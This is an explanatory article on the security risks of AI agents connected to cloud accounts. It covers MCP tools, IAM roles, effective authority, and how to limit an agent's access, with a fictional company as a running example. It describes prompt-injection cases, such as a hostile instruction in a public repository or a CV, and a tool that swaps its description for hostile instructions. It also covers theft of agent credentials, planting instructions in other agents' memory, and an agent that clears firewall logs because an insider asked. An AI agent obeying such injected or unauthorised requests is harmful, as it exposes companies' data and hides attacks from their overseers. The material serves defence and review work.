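# AI agents with cloud access: what their tools expose to an attacker, and how to assess and limit it

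## How agents are connected to cloud environments, and how an attacker comes to use them

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Companies connect agents to their cloud accounts, the rented computing environments where they run software and keep data. An engineer can then ask in plain language why a service failed last night or which programs can reach a certain database, and the agent looks up the answer and sometimes drafts a fix. An attacker who gains influence over the agent can use the same abilities to learn how the company protects its environment, find a way to stay inside it, or take data out. How much harm this could do depends on how the company has connected the agent and who can steer it.

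### The loop, and the protocol behind the tools

An agent's model only produces text. A program around it supplies the task and a list of tools, such as "read this log" or "list roles". Each tool is a function with a name, a description and some inputs. When the model writes a request for a tool, the program runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request or a final answer. For example, an agent asked why a payment service failed might read the service's log, find a refused request, look up the service's permissions and report that a recent edit removed one of them. The sequence is not fixed in advance, because each step depends on the last result.

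The function connects to the cloud with a credential, a key or token that proves an identity. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) explains that everything a customer can do in a cloud is done through calls to the provider's programming interface. Engineers make those calls through code libraries, a command line, a web console or infrastructure as code, in which files describe the resources that should exist and a program such as Terraform works out the necessary calls. Yang and colleagues built prototype agents for all four routes. An agent with a general command-line tool can attempt any call, and only the permissions behind its credential determine which ones succeed.

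Most tools now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency calls it the de facto standard in its paper on the protocol's security, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). When a new version of the specification came out in July 2026, the project's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries, and AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all endorsed the new version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

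The engineer types a question into an application, called the host, which passes it to the model. The model writes a request, and a client inside the host sends it to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers a set of tools, such as those for one cloud service. The server calls the cloud with the credential it holds, and the result returns by the same path. In the MCP architecture, the host is responsible for enforcing security policy and asking for the user's consent, and each server receives only the information it needs rather than the whole conversation.

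The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves much of the protection to whoever builds the clients and servers. Its specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, and recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. The NSA warned in May 2026 that MCP does not itself tie a session to an identity, that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities without being approved again. The July version of the specification closed some gaps. For example, each request now names its tool in a header, so a gateway between client and server can refuse a tool by name. A reviewer still learns little about an agent's limits from knowing that it uses MCP, because the credentials inside the servers set those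 limits.

### Identities, roles and access levels

Every call to the cloud is made under an identity, and the provider's identity and access management service (IAM) determines whether that identity may make it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) distinguishes users, which usually stand for one person or program, from roles, which are identities with attached permissions that a person, program or agent can take on temporarily. Administrators write the permissions into policies and attach these to identities or resources, and AWS evaluates the policies for each request a user or role makes. A role also has a trust policy, which lists who may take it on. Anyone who takes on the role receives temporary credentials and holds the role's permissions until the credentials expire.

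Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but they do much less against someone steering a running agent, because the agent's software fetches new credentials when the old ones expire.

AWS assigns every action an access level, which gives a reviewer a first idea of what a policy allows. The table's definitions come from AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries*. Most of the examples are from S3, AWS's storage service, which keeps files in containers called buckets.

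| Level | What the action does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | Shows that resources exist, without their contents | List the objects in a bucket |
| Read | Shows contents and attributes without changing them | Download a file |
| Tagging | Changes only the labels on a resource | Label a role |
| Write | Creates, deletes or modifies resources | Upload a file, delete a bucket |
| Permissions management | Changes who has access | Replace a bucket's access policy |

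The levels describe the kind of action, and a higher level does not always mean more possible harm. Downloading a customer file and looking up a bucket's region are both Read actions. In the IAM service itself, one Read action returns all users, groups, roles and policies in the account and their relationships, according to AWS's reference list. Creating a new access key for another user counts as Write, although the key lets its holder act as that user. Network rules such as firewall settings are not classed as Permissions management. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) suggests scoring permissions in a similar way, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The score deliberately leaves out confidentiality, which is covered by a separate rule on which abilities an agent may hold together.

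### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can make its calls with the permissions of the person using it or under a role of its own. With the user's permissions, it can reach whatever the user can, which is usually far more than the task needs. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding agent connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, through a broad token belonging to its user. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools, but the token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Researchers have shown that a hostile instruction in a public repository can make such an agent publish the contents of private ones. A token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented this, though the user's next task might well need more access.

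An agent with its own role has the same permissions whoever is using it. Administrators can write a narrow policy for it, withdraw the policy without touching anyone's account, and find the agent's actions under its own name in the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published in May 2026 by six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a separate identity for every agent. However, a trainee and an administrator who type the same request get the same result unless something other than the model checks who is asking.

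Under either arrangement, a reviewer needs to determine the agent's effective authority, meaning everything the agent can cause to happen, directly or through other identities and systems it can trigger. The permissions in its own policy are only part of that.

### Three ways in

An attacker can use an agent's tools without breaking into the cloud account. They can plant instructions in text the agent reads or run code where the agent's software holds its credentials. An attacker who is a legitimate user with fewer rights than the agent can ask it to use the tools for them.

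Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard to prevent by comparing it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can stop SQL injection completely because a database engine can treat a form's contents as data rather than commands. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the user's request and any retrieved documents. The article gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

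Filters help, as does training models to rank the user's instructions above anything in retrieved material, but these methods only lower the odds that an injection succeeds, and David C doubts that any method will bring them to zero. System designers should therefore assume that an attacker will do the worst that direct access to the tools allows, and put limits outside the model to contain the damage. David C also cites a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Few useful cloud agents could follow this rule strictly. An agent that reads web pages, for example, would lose nearly all its privileges, because a stranger could have written the text. The rule still helps designers identify where injections could enter, including sources that seem internal, such as application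 logs, through which researchers have documented injections.

**Code with access to credentials.** MCP servers and the packages they load are ordinary software, often from third parties, with access to whatever credentials the agent's tools use. An attacker who tampers with one of them, or publishes a malicious tool under a name close to a genuine one, can call the cloud directly or steal the credentials for use elsewhere. These attacks bypass the model, so neither its training to refuse harmful requests nor the instructions in its prompt protect against them. Approving a tool at installation is also a weak safeguard, because the tool can change later. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server first advertised a harmless tool, then replaced its description with hostile instructions after the second use, causing the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. That attack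 also relied on the model reading the tool's description. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to allow only listed tools in listed versions, verify those versions regularly, and issue credentials that expire when the job is complete. Giving each server its own narrow credential would also keep one bad tool from gaining the permissions of all the others.

A legitimate user with fewer rights than an agent may also try to exploit the agent's access. Security engineers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged party induces a trusted program to use its privileges on that party's behalf. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* gives an example without AI. A company lets an outside firm assume a role in its account to monitor its spending. Another customer of the firm submits the name of that role as its own, and the firm then accesses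 the company's account on that customer's behalf. To prevent this, the firm assigns each customer an identifier and attaches it to the requests it makes for that customer. The role's trust policy accepts only the company's identifier, and customers can't change which identifier the firm attaches.

The six agencies give a hypothetical example. An organisation deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence, and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. It reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. A malicious actor then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through carefully worded requests, uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments, which a normal user could not do. The attack triggers no alerts. This example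 combines two routes because the attacker starts from a compromised tool, but the agencies also describe the simpler form, in which a low-privileged user manipulates a high-privileged agent.

A closer example in the same guidance is an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and, in the same message, to clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both and nothing checks who sent the message, so the insider needs neither hidden text nor a stolen key.

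AWS's fix works better against this route than against prompt injection. If the program around the model attaches the requesting user's identity to every tool call, and the tool refuses actions that user isn't allowed to take, the trainee's request fails however it is worded. The program must supply the identity because a persuasive message can get a model to accept almost any claim about who is asking. The check doesn't stop prompt injection when a privileged user asks an innocent question and the agent reads a hostile web page while answering it, because the resulting call carries the identity of someone who is allowed to make it.

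### Why the audit record looks normal

A cloud audit log records which identity made a call, when, and whether the cloud allowed it. When an attacker works through an agent, these entries are all accurate, because the agent's role did make the call and its policy did permit it. The log does not record the web page or message that led to the call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that the result in the procurement case is "audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection". Systems that raise alerts on unusual behaviour also have difficulty detecting such an attack, because an agent with a wide remit makes varied calls in normal use.

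The rest of the evidence is in the agent's own records of who made a request, what the tools returned, and which calls followed. But the NSA found that many MCP implementations log nothing or only minimal operational data, and it asks for a traceable sequence of actions across sessions. An investigator who can match each entry in the cloud's log to a specific user's request can at least see that a question about a billing error led to a download of role policies. To protect that evidence, the agencies advise denying agents write access to logs and requiring human approval for any request to delete audit records.

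### An example account

A fictional company has one AWS account with twelve roles. One role belongs to the agent that its engineers use for troubleshooting. The company's deployment pipeline, which automatically checks and applies infrastructure code, uses a deployment role that can change permissions. A backup role can read the customer database. The other nine are service roles, which the company's applications use.

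The agent can read all IAM data, propose changes to the infrastructure code repository, read application and audit logs, and fetch web pages. Its role cannot open the customer database or change permissions. AWS classifies everything the agent does inside the account as List or Read, so a reviewer who looked only at its policy would call it read-only. The policy doesn't show that the agent can propose code changes and fetch web pages, because those actions happen outside IAM.

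An attacker could use any of the three routes to this agent. Strangers write the web pages it fetches, and some of what they send to the company's applications ends up in the logs it reads. Each of its tools runs on a server whose code someone could alter. Any employee who can message the agent can ask it for the audit logs or the deployment role's permissions, which most of them could not look up themselves.

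## Listing what the agent can really do

To find the effective authority of the fictional company's agent, a reviewer has to read its policy and tool list together, then trace which other identities each tool can trigger. Parkinson and colleagues express effective authority as a set of pairs of an operation and a resource, such as deletion and a particular bucket. The set applies to a given moment because credentials expire and people add tools, so a list that was right at approval can be wrong a month later.

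### The procedure

For every tool, the reviewer records:

1. the credential behind it, meaning the role, token or key that the tool's server presents, and when it expires;
2. everything that credential permits, including what the tool never uses;
3. whatever those permissions can set in motion under another identity.

The first two entries can be filled in from the tool servers' configuration and IAM. The agent is a poor source, because its model receives the tools' names and descriptions but normally nothing about the credentials. Users see even less. Itamar Apelblat, who runs the security company Token Security, points out in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026) that a user may see only a helpful assistant, not the connection with live credentials behind it. Whoever set up the assistant decided on that access outside the company's normal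 access reviews.

The second entry covers everything the credential allows, because an attacker who takes over a tool's server or steals its key can bypass the tool. If a tool called "read this log" runs with a key that can also delete logs, the attacker can delete them even though the model can't.

Most of the work goes into the third entry. The reviewer gives each new identity its own row, with its permissions and whatever they can trigger, and continues until a pass adds no new identity. An account has a limited number of roles, so the search ends, although it may lead out of the account into a code host, another cloud or a subscription service. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expects large companies to have agents running across all of these. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), she says she doesn't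 think the industry has fully solved how to govern them as one environment.

### Identities behind the tools

A code interpreter is a closed environment in which an agent can run programs it has written. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the interpreters on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, have their own IAM roles. When an agent runs code in one, AWS checks the interpreter's permissions instead of the agent's. An agent with almost no permissions of its own can therefore have broad ones through the interpreter, while its list of tools shows only "run code".

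Delegation between agents has a similar effect. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) covers a report by Arrakis Security, which found agents that could pass a task to another agent running under its own credentials. The first agent then receives output produced with permissions it lacks. Neither agent's permissions change, so a reviewer who compares their policies will find nothing wrong with either.

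An agent's tool can also run an ordinary cloud program. According to Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack*, AgentCore's gateway can turn a company's existing interfaces, remote MCP servers and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on request) into tools that many agents share. Each Lambda function has a role that somebody chose for the function's original purpose, perhaps before the company had any agents. Deployment pipelines usually have more rights than these functions because they create and change many kinds of resources.

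The combined permissions of every identity on the list are an upper limit on the agent's effective authority, which may be much lower depending on how far the agent controls what the other identities do. If a function only restarts one named server, the agent gains just that ability, however broad the function's role is. A code interpreter runs whatever code the agent sends, so the agent gains everything the interpreter's role permits. Another agent falls between these two cases because its model determines how it responds to a request. But nobody can count on a model to refuse a well-worded request, so a careful reviewer assumes that the first agent can use all of the second agent's permissions.

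Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, wrote on 23 November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should at most inherit that employee's permissions, and Observer reports that he expects many jobs to call for less. This is a sensible limit on the credential, but the third entry is still needed, because an employee who can start a function with a powerful role has effective authority beyond their own permissions. The agent inherits that authority too, and is easier to mislead with a hostile web page than most employees are. The credential entry is getting easier to fill in. At its conference in early December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity (ITPro, *Trust and security top of mind*, 2026).

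### The fictional agent, tool by tool

For the company's troubleshooting agent, a first pass might produce this table.

| Tool | Credential | What the credential permits | What it can set in motion under another identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query IAM | The agent's role | List and read all IAM data; read application and audit logs | Nothing |
| Read logs | The agent's role | The same | Nothing |
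| Propose infrastructure code | A token for the code repository | Submit changes to one repository | The pipeline checks changes, and applies accepted ones under the deployment role |
| Fetch web pages | None | Any request that the agent's machine can send | Any service that answers this machine without asking for a credential |

The first two tools share a role, so a flaw in the server that reads logs also exposes the IAM data. Giving each tool its own role would prevent this.

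The deployment role now gets its own row. It can change permissions, so it could give itself or the agent access to anything the other ten roles can reach, including the customer database that the backup role reads. The list has grown from one identity to two and then to all twelve. The agent's own policy still doesn't let it open the database, but the agent may be able to reach it in two steps through the deployment role.

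The risk from this path depends on who can approve a change. If the token only lets the agent submit proposals and an engineer must approve each one, an attacker also has to get a harmful change past that engineer. If the token can approve changes as well, only the pipeline's automatic checks can stop a harmful one. The reviewer should also find out which role runs those checks, because they typically start before anyone has looked at the proposal. A read-only role would be safer for them than the deployment role.

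The row for fetching web pages is the easiest to overlook because the tool has no credential. But its requests are sent from the agent's machine, and some internal services trust requests based on where they come from. On most clouds, one of these is the metadata service, which returns the credentials of the machine's role.

### Cases in which the role decided the damage

Security researchers have repeatedly started from one agent and reached data unrelated to its job. Their first step varied, but how far they could go from there depended mostly on the role attached to the agent or its interpreter. In several cases, the platform had supplied that role by default.

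In April 2026, Unit 42 reported on the AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line program that sets up a new agent with a role, a memory store for what it retains from conversations, and a container image, which is a packaged copy of a program and its files. The toolkit wrote the role's policies with wildcards, which match every resource of a type, instead of naming the new agent's own resources. An attacker who compromised one agent could therefore read and alter the memories of all agents in the account, run code in every interpreter, download every container image and start any other agent. Reaching another agent's memory required the memory's identifier, but Unit 42 found identifiers inside the images. The excess permission on images therefore removed the little protection the memories had, which a reviewer could miss by judging each permission separately.

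Unit 42 had reported this to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that such roles "should never be used in a production system". The remedy is to give each production agent its own role, limited to that agent's resources. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* adds that the problem has no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. A company that scans only for catalogued flaws would therefore miss it.

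*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), which the security company Zenity published on 8 October 2026, explains that anyone who could chat with a single public agent could get it to hand over its role's temporary credentials. SC Media traces this to AgentCore's use of an old version of the metadata service, the internal service that gives programs on a cloud machine their credentials. The credentials also worked outside AWS's platform. Because the default role covered AgentCore resources across the whole region, they gave access to the source code, private conversations, memory and stored keys of every agent in the same account and region. The researchers could also plant instructions in other agents' long-term memory that would remain after the stolen credentials expired. A narrow role would have limited the damage to the first agent.

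AWS fixed the two causes months apart. Zenity reported the metadata problem on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. On 14 February, AgentCore switched all newly deployed agents to the newer version of the metadata service, which requires a caller to obtain a session token first. Zenity found the role unchanged on 22 June, but by 29 September it could no longer start other agents, read private conversations or retrieve stored secrets. AWS did not tell Zenity when it had made the change.

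AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability, and its spokesperson called the findings "expected and documented behavior". AWS did warn customers in its documentation, but that does little for a team that accepts the default without reading the documentation. AWS eventually reduced the role's permissions. Companies that deployed agents before that change should check the roles their agents have now, because a new default does not necessarily alter existing roles.

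A role can decide the damage even when the entry point is a plain software bug. On 28 September 2026 the security company BeyondTrust described two flaws in AgentCore's Python development kit, in a helper that installs packages in the code interpreter. As Infosecurity Magazine reports, a specially written package name could make the interpreter run commands, and the researchers then read the temporary credentials of its role. This required three conditions:

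- input that an attacker could influence reached the helper;
- the development kit was a vulnerable version;
- the company had set up a custom interpreter with a role attached.

The isolation around the interpreter was not broken, so without a role there would have been no credentials to read. AWS's first fix, in version 1.6.1, was incomplete, and version 1.18.1 fixed the remaining flaw. AWS advises customers to upgrade to at least that version and to keep untrusted or model-generated package names away from the helper. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role where the code doesn't need AWS, which would also protect against the next such bug.

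Google's platform had a similar weakness. NCN Online's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Identifies Security Risks in Google Cloud* reports that agents on Vertex AI Agent Engine received broad permissions by default through their service accounts (Google's term for the identities that programs use). Unit 42 built an agent that looked legitimate but extracted its own credentials, which let the researchers read data in the customer's cloud storage and see restricted internal parts of the platform. Unlike in AgentCorruption, the attacker supplies the agent, so the company also has to control who may deploy one. Google responded by clarifying its documentation, and Unit 42 recommends replacing the default with a dedicated service account for each agent.

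Misunderstanding an agent's permissions can cause trouble even without an attacker. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had contributed to an outage at AWS. According to Docker, Amazon disputed the account and blamed misconfigured access controls. LeadDev reports Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but in this case had broader permissions than the engineers expected. If Amazon is right, an accurate inventory of Kiro's permissions would have exposed the problem beforehand.

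### Permissions and agents that nobody uses

Most identities use only a small part of the permissions they hold. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, automated jobs that often serve as deployment pipelines, had more privileges than they needed. People and fixed programs mostly leave excess permissions unused, but an agent is more likely to use them because its model chooses among whatever tools it has. Parkinson and colleagues also report tests across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a more limited one would have been enough.

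Some agents keep their access after they stop running. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over twelve weeks and found that about 76% of those still enabled had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for at least 180. The 60-day figure may overstate how many have been abandoned, since some agents may run only once a quarter. The report also found that outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a request that the agent could not verify. Among chatbots that can act through tools, Token Security found that 65.4% had never been used but still had working credentials.

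Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* describes a survey by 1Password, which makes password and credential software. In May and June 2026, 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. Respondents reported that agents accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved, and that 40% of the developers gave agents access that lasts beyond the task. The twofold figure is rough because respondents were estimating, often about systems with poor records. All three companies also sell products that address the problems they measured. Their samples differ too much to combine the numbers, but all three found access that went beyond its purpose.

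These findings suggest that each agent's inventory entry should also show who or what can start it, when it last ran, and which person authorised its access. Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, argues that this person should be responsible for what the agent does with the access, even if someone else typed the request. Respondents to the survey disagreed widely about who is responsible, and 5% named the agent itself.

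The reviewer can then compare what each credential permits with what the cloud's audit log shows it has used. If the fictional agent has read application logs every day for three months but has never read the audit log, the company could withdraw its permission to read the audit log. Engineers may still need that log after a break-in, and the company could reasonably grant access for the investigation and let it expire afterwards.

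## Judging identity queries: what a map of permissions gives away

The fictional company's troubleshooting agent can read all IAM data. IAM records describe how the company protects everything else in the account, so a reviewer should consider what someone could work out from the agent's answers. This access can look like the safest part of the grant because the queries change nothing and open no customer files.

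### What the queries return

The basic queries list the account's users, groups and roles and return the policies attached to each. Policies often name the resources they cover, such as databases and buckets. Trust policies show which outside firms may take on a role and the identifiers those firms attach to their requests, though an attacker gains little from knowing an identifier.

An agent can collect nearly all of this with the single Read action already mentioned, documented in AWS's *GetAccountAuthorizationDetails*. *Downloading Account IAM Details*, from the manual for Cloudsplaining, a program that reviews AWS permissions, puts the resulting file at around 100 kilobytes per account, which a current model can read in one go. AWS's ready-made SecurityAudit policy allows the download, and so do many other policies that permit reading IAM. An administrator who attaches one of them to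 an agent's role may not realise that it lets the agent read the whole configuration.

The caller can filter the results, for example to see only roles, but the filter doesn't protect the company because the caller chooses it. The permission covers the whole account, according to Alchemy's *GetAccountAuthorizationDetails*, documentation for a cloud development library. A company that wants the agent to see only part of its IAM data has to deny this call and allow narrower ones.

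Other queries return the date a credential was last used. AWS recommends regular credential reports, which show when each long-lived key was last rotated and used, and in which service and region. Reviewers use these reports to find unneeded keys, but an attacker could use them to find keys that nobody is watching. Deleting unused keys removes the unneeded access and leaves an attacker fewer unwatched keys to find.

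An agent can also have AWS check whether an identity has a permission. AWS's *SimulatePrincipalPolicy* describes a call that takes a user, group or role and a list of actions and resources, and calculates which actions the policies allow. For a user, it includes the policies of every group the user belongs to. Someone can therefore find out whether the backup role may read the customer database, without reading a policy or trying to open the database. The result can differ from what happens in practice because the simulation doesn't reproduce every condition of a live request. Other clouds offer similar help. Google's customers, for example, can ask Gemini Cloud Assist to find misconfigurations.

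### The account as a graph

These records are enough to draw an entitlement map, a directed graph in which each identity and each resource is a point. An arrow runs from identity *u* to identity *v* if *u* can act with *v*'s permissions, and from an identity to a resource if the identity can open that resource. An identity can reach a resource if a chain of arrows leads from it to the resource.

To find everything reachable from *u*, a program follows each arrow out of *u*, then each arrow out of the points it reaches, and stops when it finds nothing new. It follows each arrow at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph, and an ordinary laptop can search an account with thousands of roles. Drawing the arrows correctly is harder, because one policy can deny what another allows, and many permissions apply only under certain conditions.

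An arrow from one role to another can mean that the first role can take on the second, rewrite its permissions, or change the code of a program that runs under it. In the last case, the new code has all of the second role's permissions. Trust policies don't show this kind of arrow, so a reviewer who checks only who may take on which role will miss it.

Suppose that one of the fictional company's nine service roles belongs to a reporting application. An engineer once let it replace the code of the nightly backup program in order to fix a fault, and nobody withdrew the permission. The graph then has these arrows:

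- The deployment role has an arrow to each of the other eleven roles, because it can change permissions.
- The reporting role has an arrow to the backup role.
- The backup role has an arrow to the customer database.
- The other eight service roles have arrows only to their own applications' files and queues.
- The agent's role has arrows to the IAM data and the logs, and none to another role. Its route through the deployment pipeline lies outside IAM, so a map drawn only from IAM data leaves it out.

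Three of the twelve roles can therefore reach the customer database. The backup role does so in one step, and the reporting and deployment roles in two.

The deployment role matters most to a defender because it can reach the whole account. The company can't remove its arrows without stopping the pipeline, so it has to control who can use the role. The backup role is the last step on both of the longer paths, so it is a good place to strictly limit which programs may open the database and to set an alert for any unusual read. A reviewer would most easily overlook the reporting role, since neither its name nor its job suggests access to customer data. It is also the easiest to fix, because withdrawing one permission deletes its arrow and leaves only two roles that can reach the database.

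### Guessing and asking

An attacker who can't see the map of permissions has to guess, and the cloud refuses most wrong guesses. Those refusals help defenders. For example, in an AWS worked example for incident investigators, failed IAM operations are among the alerts the security team receives.

Even an attacker who can read an account's permissions may guess which identities have administrator rights. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe an intrusion that their team at the security company Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The attacker had found access keys in public storage buckets, and the keys belonged to a user in a group with read-only access to the account. The attacker listed the account's roles and tried to take on the ones with administrative-sounding names, but AWS refused. The attacker next went after a user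 called adminGH, who turned out to have no administrator rights. Later attempts targeted account numbers that didn't belong to the victim's organisation.

An attacker who can question a company's agent may avoid most of these mistakes, because the agent can read the policies, follow the arrows and explain the result in a sentence. An intrusion that Unit 42 investigated gives an idea of how much a model can do with this kind of material. The attacker's own agents left behind an 80-page technical audit of the victim's security, with dozens of findings they had exploited.

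The agent's queries all succeed because its role has permission to make them, so an alert on refused requests won't catch this. But the queries are still recorded in CloudTrail, the audit log that AWS tells investigators to examine, and can be matched with the agent's own records of who asked. *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource*, from the security software company Elastic, describes a detection rule that treats a burst of varied read-only calls as possible reconnaissance. Elastic advises investigators to check whether the identity normally makes such calls or belongs to automation. Both are true of a troubleshooting agent, so these checks don't show that its queries are harmless. The company running the agent should therefore write a separate rule that compares the roles the agent looks up with the task it was given. The rule would flag, for example, a query about the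 backup role made in response to a question about a failed payment.

### The case for giving an agent this access

The map is also useful to defenders. Missing permissions cause many failures in a cloud account, and an agent that can read the failing service's policies can often find the problem in a minute. Access reviews are slow and dull, and people tend to approve what they approved last time. An agent could check when each permission was last used and list the ones to withdraw. The list would usually be long, because most identities use few of their permissions.

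A more general argument for openness is that a map helps an attacker only if it contains a path worth following, and a company can't remove paths it can't see. In the fictional account, an agent with full IAM access could find the reporting role's leftover permission on its first day. If the company removes that permission, an attacker who later reads the map will learn much less from it.

I think this argument is right about the company's need for a map, but it doesn't follow that an agent open to chat and web pages should hold one. A scheduled program that takes no requests and reads no text from strangers can read the configuration every night, draw the graph and report any new arrow to a named engineer. Legitimate review tools can need very broad access. AccuKnox's *AWS IAM Permissions Reference* lists 403 read-only permissions for one company's scanner, none of which lets it read the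 contents of stored files. Broad access is easier to accept in a fixed scanner than in an agent because a user can't talk the scanner into a different task. The company using the scanner still has to trust the vendor, which will hold a detailed description of the account.

### Narrower answers

Once a separate program handles access reviews, the agent needs only enough IAM data for troubleshooting. The table compares four restrictions in the fictional account. A role counts as readable if the agent can see its policies.

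| Restriction | What engineers can still ask | Readable roles, of twelve | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anything | 12 | The whole graph |
| One named role per task | Why this service fails | 1 | The resources its policies name |
| Yes-or-no answers from an intermediary | Whether a role may take an action | 0 | One fact per question |
| Deployment and backup roles excluded | Most troubleshooting questions | 10 | Arrows that lead towards the excluded roles |
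| No bulk listing, at most three roles per task | How a few roles compare | 3 | All twelve over four tasks |

An engineer selects the failing service, and a program outside the model issues a credential that can read only that service's role. If the model could choose the role, an attacker would only need to persuade it to choose another. The simulation call needs the same limit. AWS's *IAM* gives an example policy that allows simulation for every user, group and role in the account, and a reviewer should replace its wildcard with the one role. Some roles are risky to expose even on their own. If the task concerns the reporting application, for example, the agent will see that the application's role can replace the backup program's code. It won't see that the backup role can open the customer database, but an attacker could guess that.

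A small intermediary program can hold the IAM credential itself and give the model only yes-or-no answers. It accepts a role, an action and a resource, runs the simulation and returns "allowed" or "refused", so the model never sees a policy. This keeps much of the benefit for troubleshooting, although an engineer who gets "refused" has to use their own account to find out which policy to change.

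An attacker could still rebuild the map by asking many questions. With twelve roles, checking whether each one can act through each of the others takes at least 12 × 11 = 132 questions. A limit of ten questions a day for each requester would stretch this to two weeks and give the security team time to notice. The limit does little against an attacker who guesses well, because one question about the reporting role and the backup program would reveal the link that matters. The intermediary should refuse questions about any role unrelated to the requester's work, and give the same refusal when a role doesn't exist. Resources are less of a problem. AWS lets callers simulate access to ones that don't exist, so an "allowed" result doesn't confirm that a bucket exists.

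Hiding the deployment and backup roles leaves ten readable, including the agent's own. The reporting role's policy still names the backup program, so an attacker can tell that it leads to something hidden. Refusing a query about a role also shows an attacker that the role is important. On AWS, the company also has to deny the call that covers the whole account, because that call can't leave out individual roles. Names are a poor guide to which roles to hide, as the Sysdig attacker found with adminGH. A reviewer would do better to use the graph to find and exclude every role that can reach sensitive data. Here that includes the reporting role, which leaves nine readable.

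**Limits on bulk listing.** The company denies any call that returns all identities at once and caps how many roles the agent may read in each task. With a cap of three, an attacker can still read all twelve roles in four tasks. The cap should therefore apply to each requester over a longer period, and the agent shouldn't keep policies in memory between tasks. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent can retain information after losing the permission it used to read it. They propose that a session keep its record of sensitive access until the agent's context is discarded, and that repeated requests for more authority become steadily harder to make. They haven't yet tried the scheme in practice.

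For the fictional agent, I would use the intermediary and also exclude the three roles that can reach the database. The agent could then get yes-or-no answers about the other nine roles but couldn't read any role in full. Engineers who need more information can look it up with their own credentials.

### What speed adds

Two intrusions in AWS accounts show how quickly an attacker can turn read access into control. Both attackers used their own AI rather than an agent belonging to the victim. In the Sysdig case, the attacker searched for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service, but the account had none.

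The attacker in the Sysdig case went from stolen keys to running code with administrator rights in eight minutes. The user whose keys had leaked could replace the code of an existing Lambda function, and that function ran under an administrative role. In the graph, this was one arrow from an ordinary user to a role that could reach everything. The attacker went on to use 19 identities, counting separate sessions of the same role. They also read the findings of IAM Access Analyzer, AWS's service for spotting outside access, internal access paths and unused permissions. Defenders use those findings to remove paths, and Brucato and Clark advise companies to monitor who lists them. They also advise giving functions only the permissions they need and letting only the identities that deploy code change it.

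Brucato and Clark infer the use of AI from the speed and style of the attacker's code, the invented account numbers and a link to a code repository that doesn't exist. Their evidence is strong but indirect. According to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, AWS replied that its services had operated as designed and blamed the misconfigured buckets. This is compatible with Sysdig's account, since the attacker didn't need to exploit a flaw in AWS.

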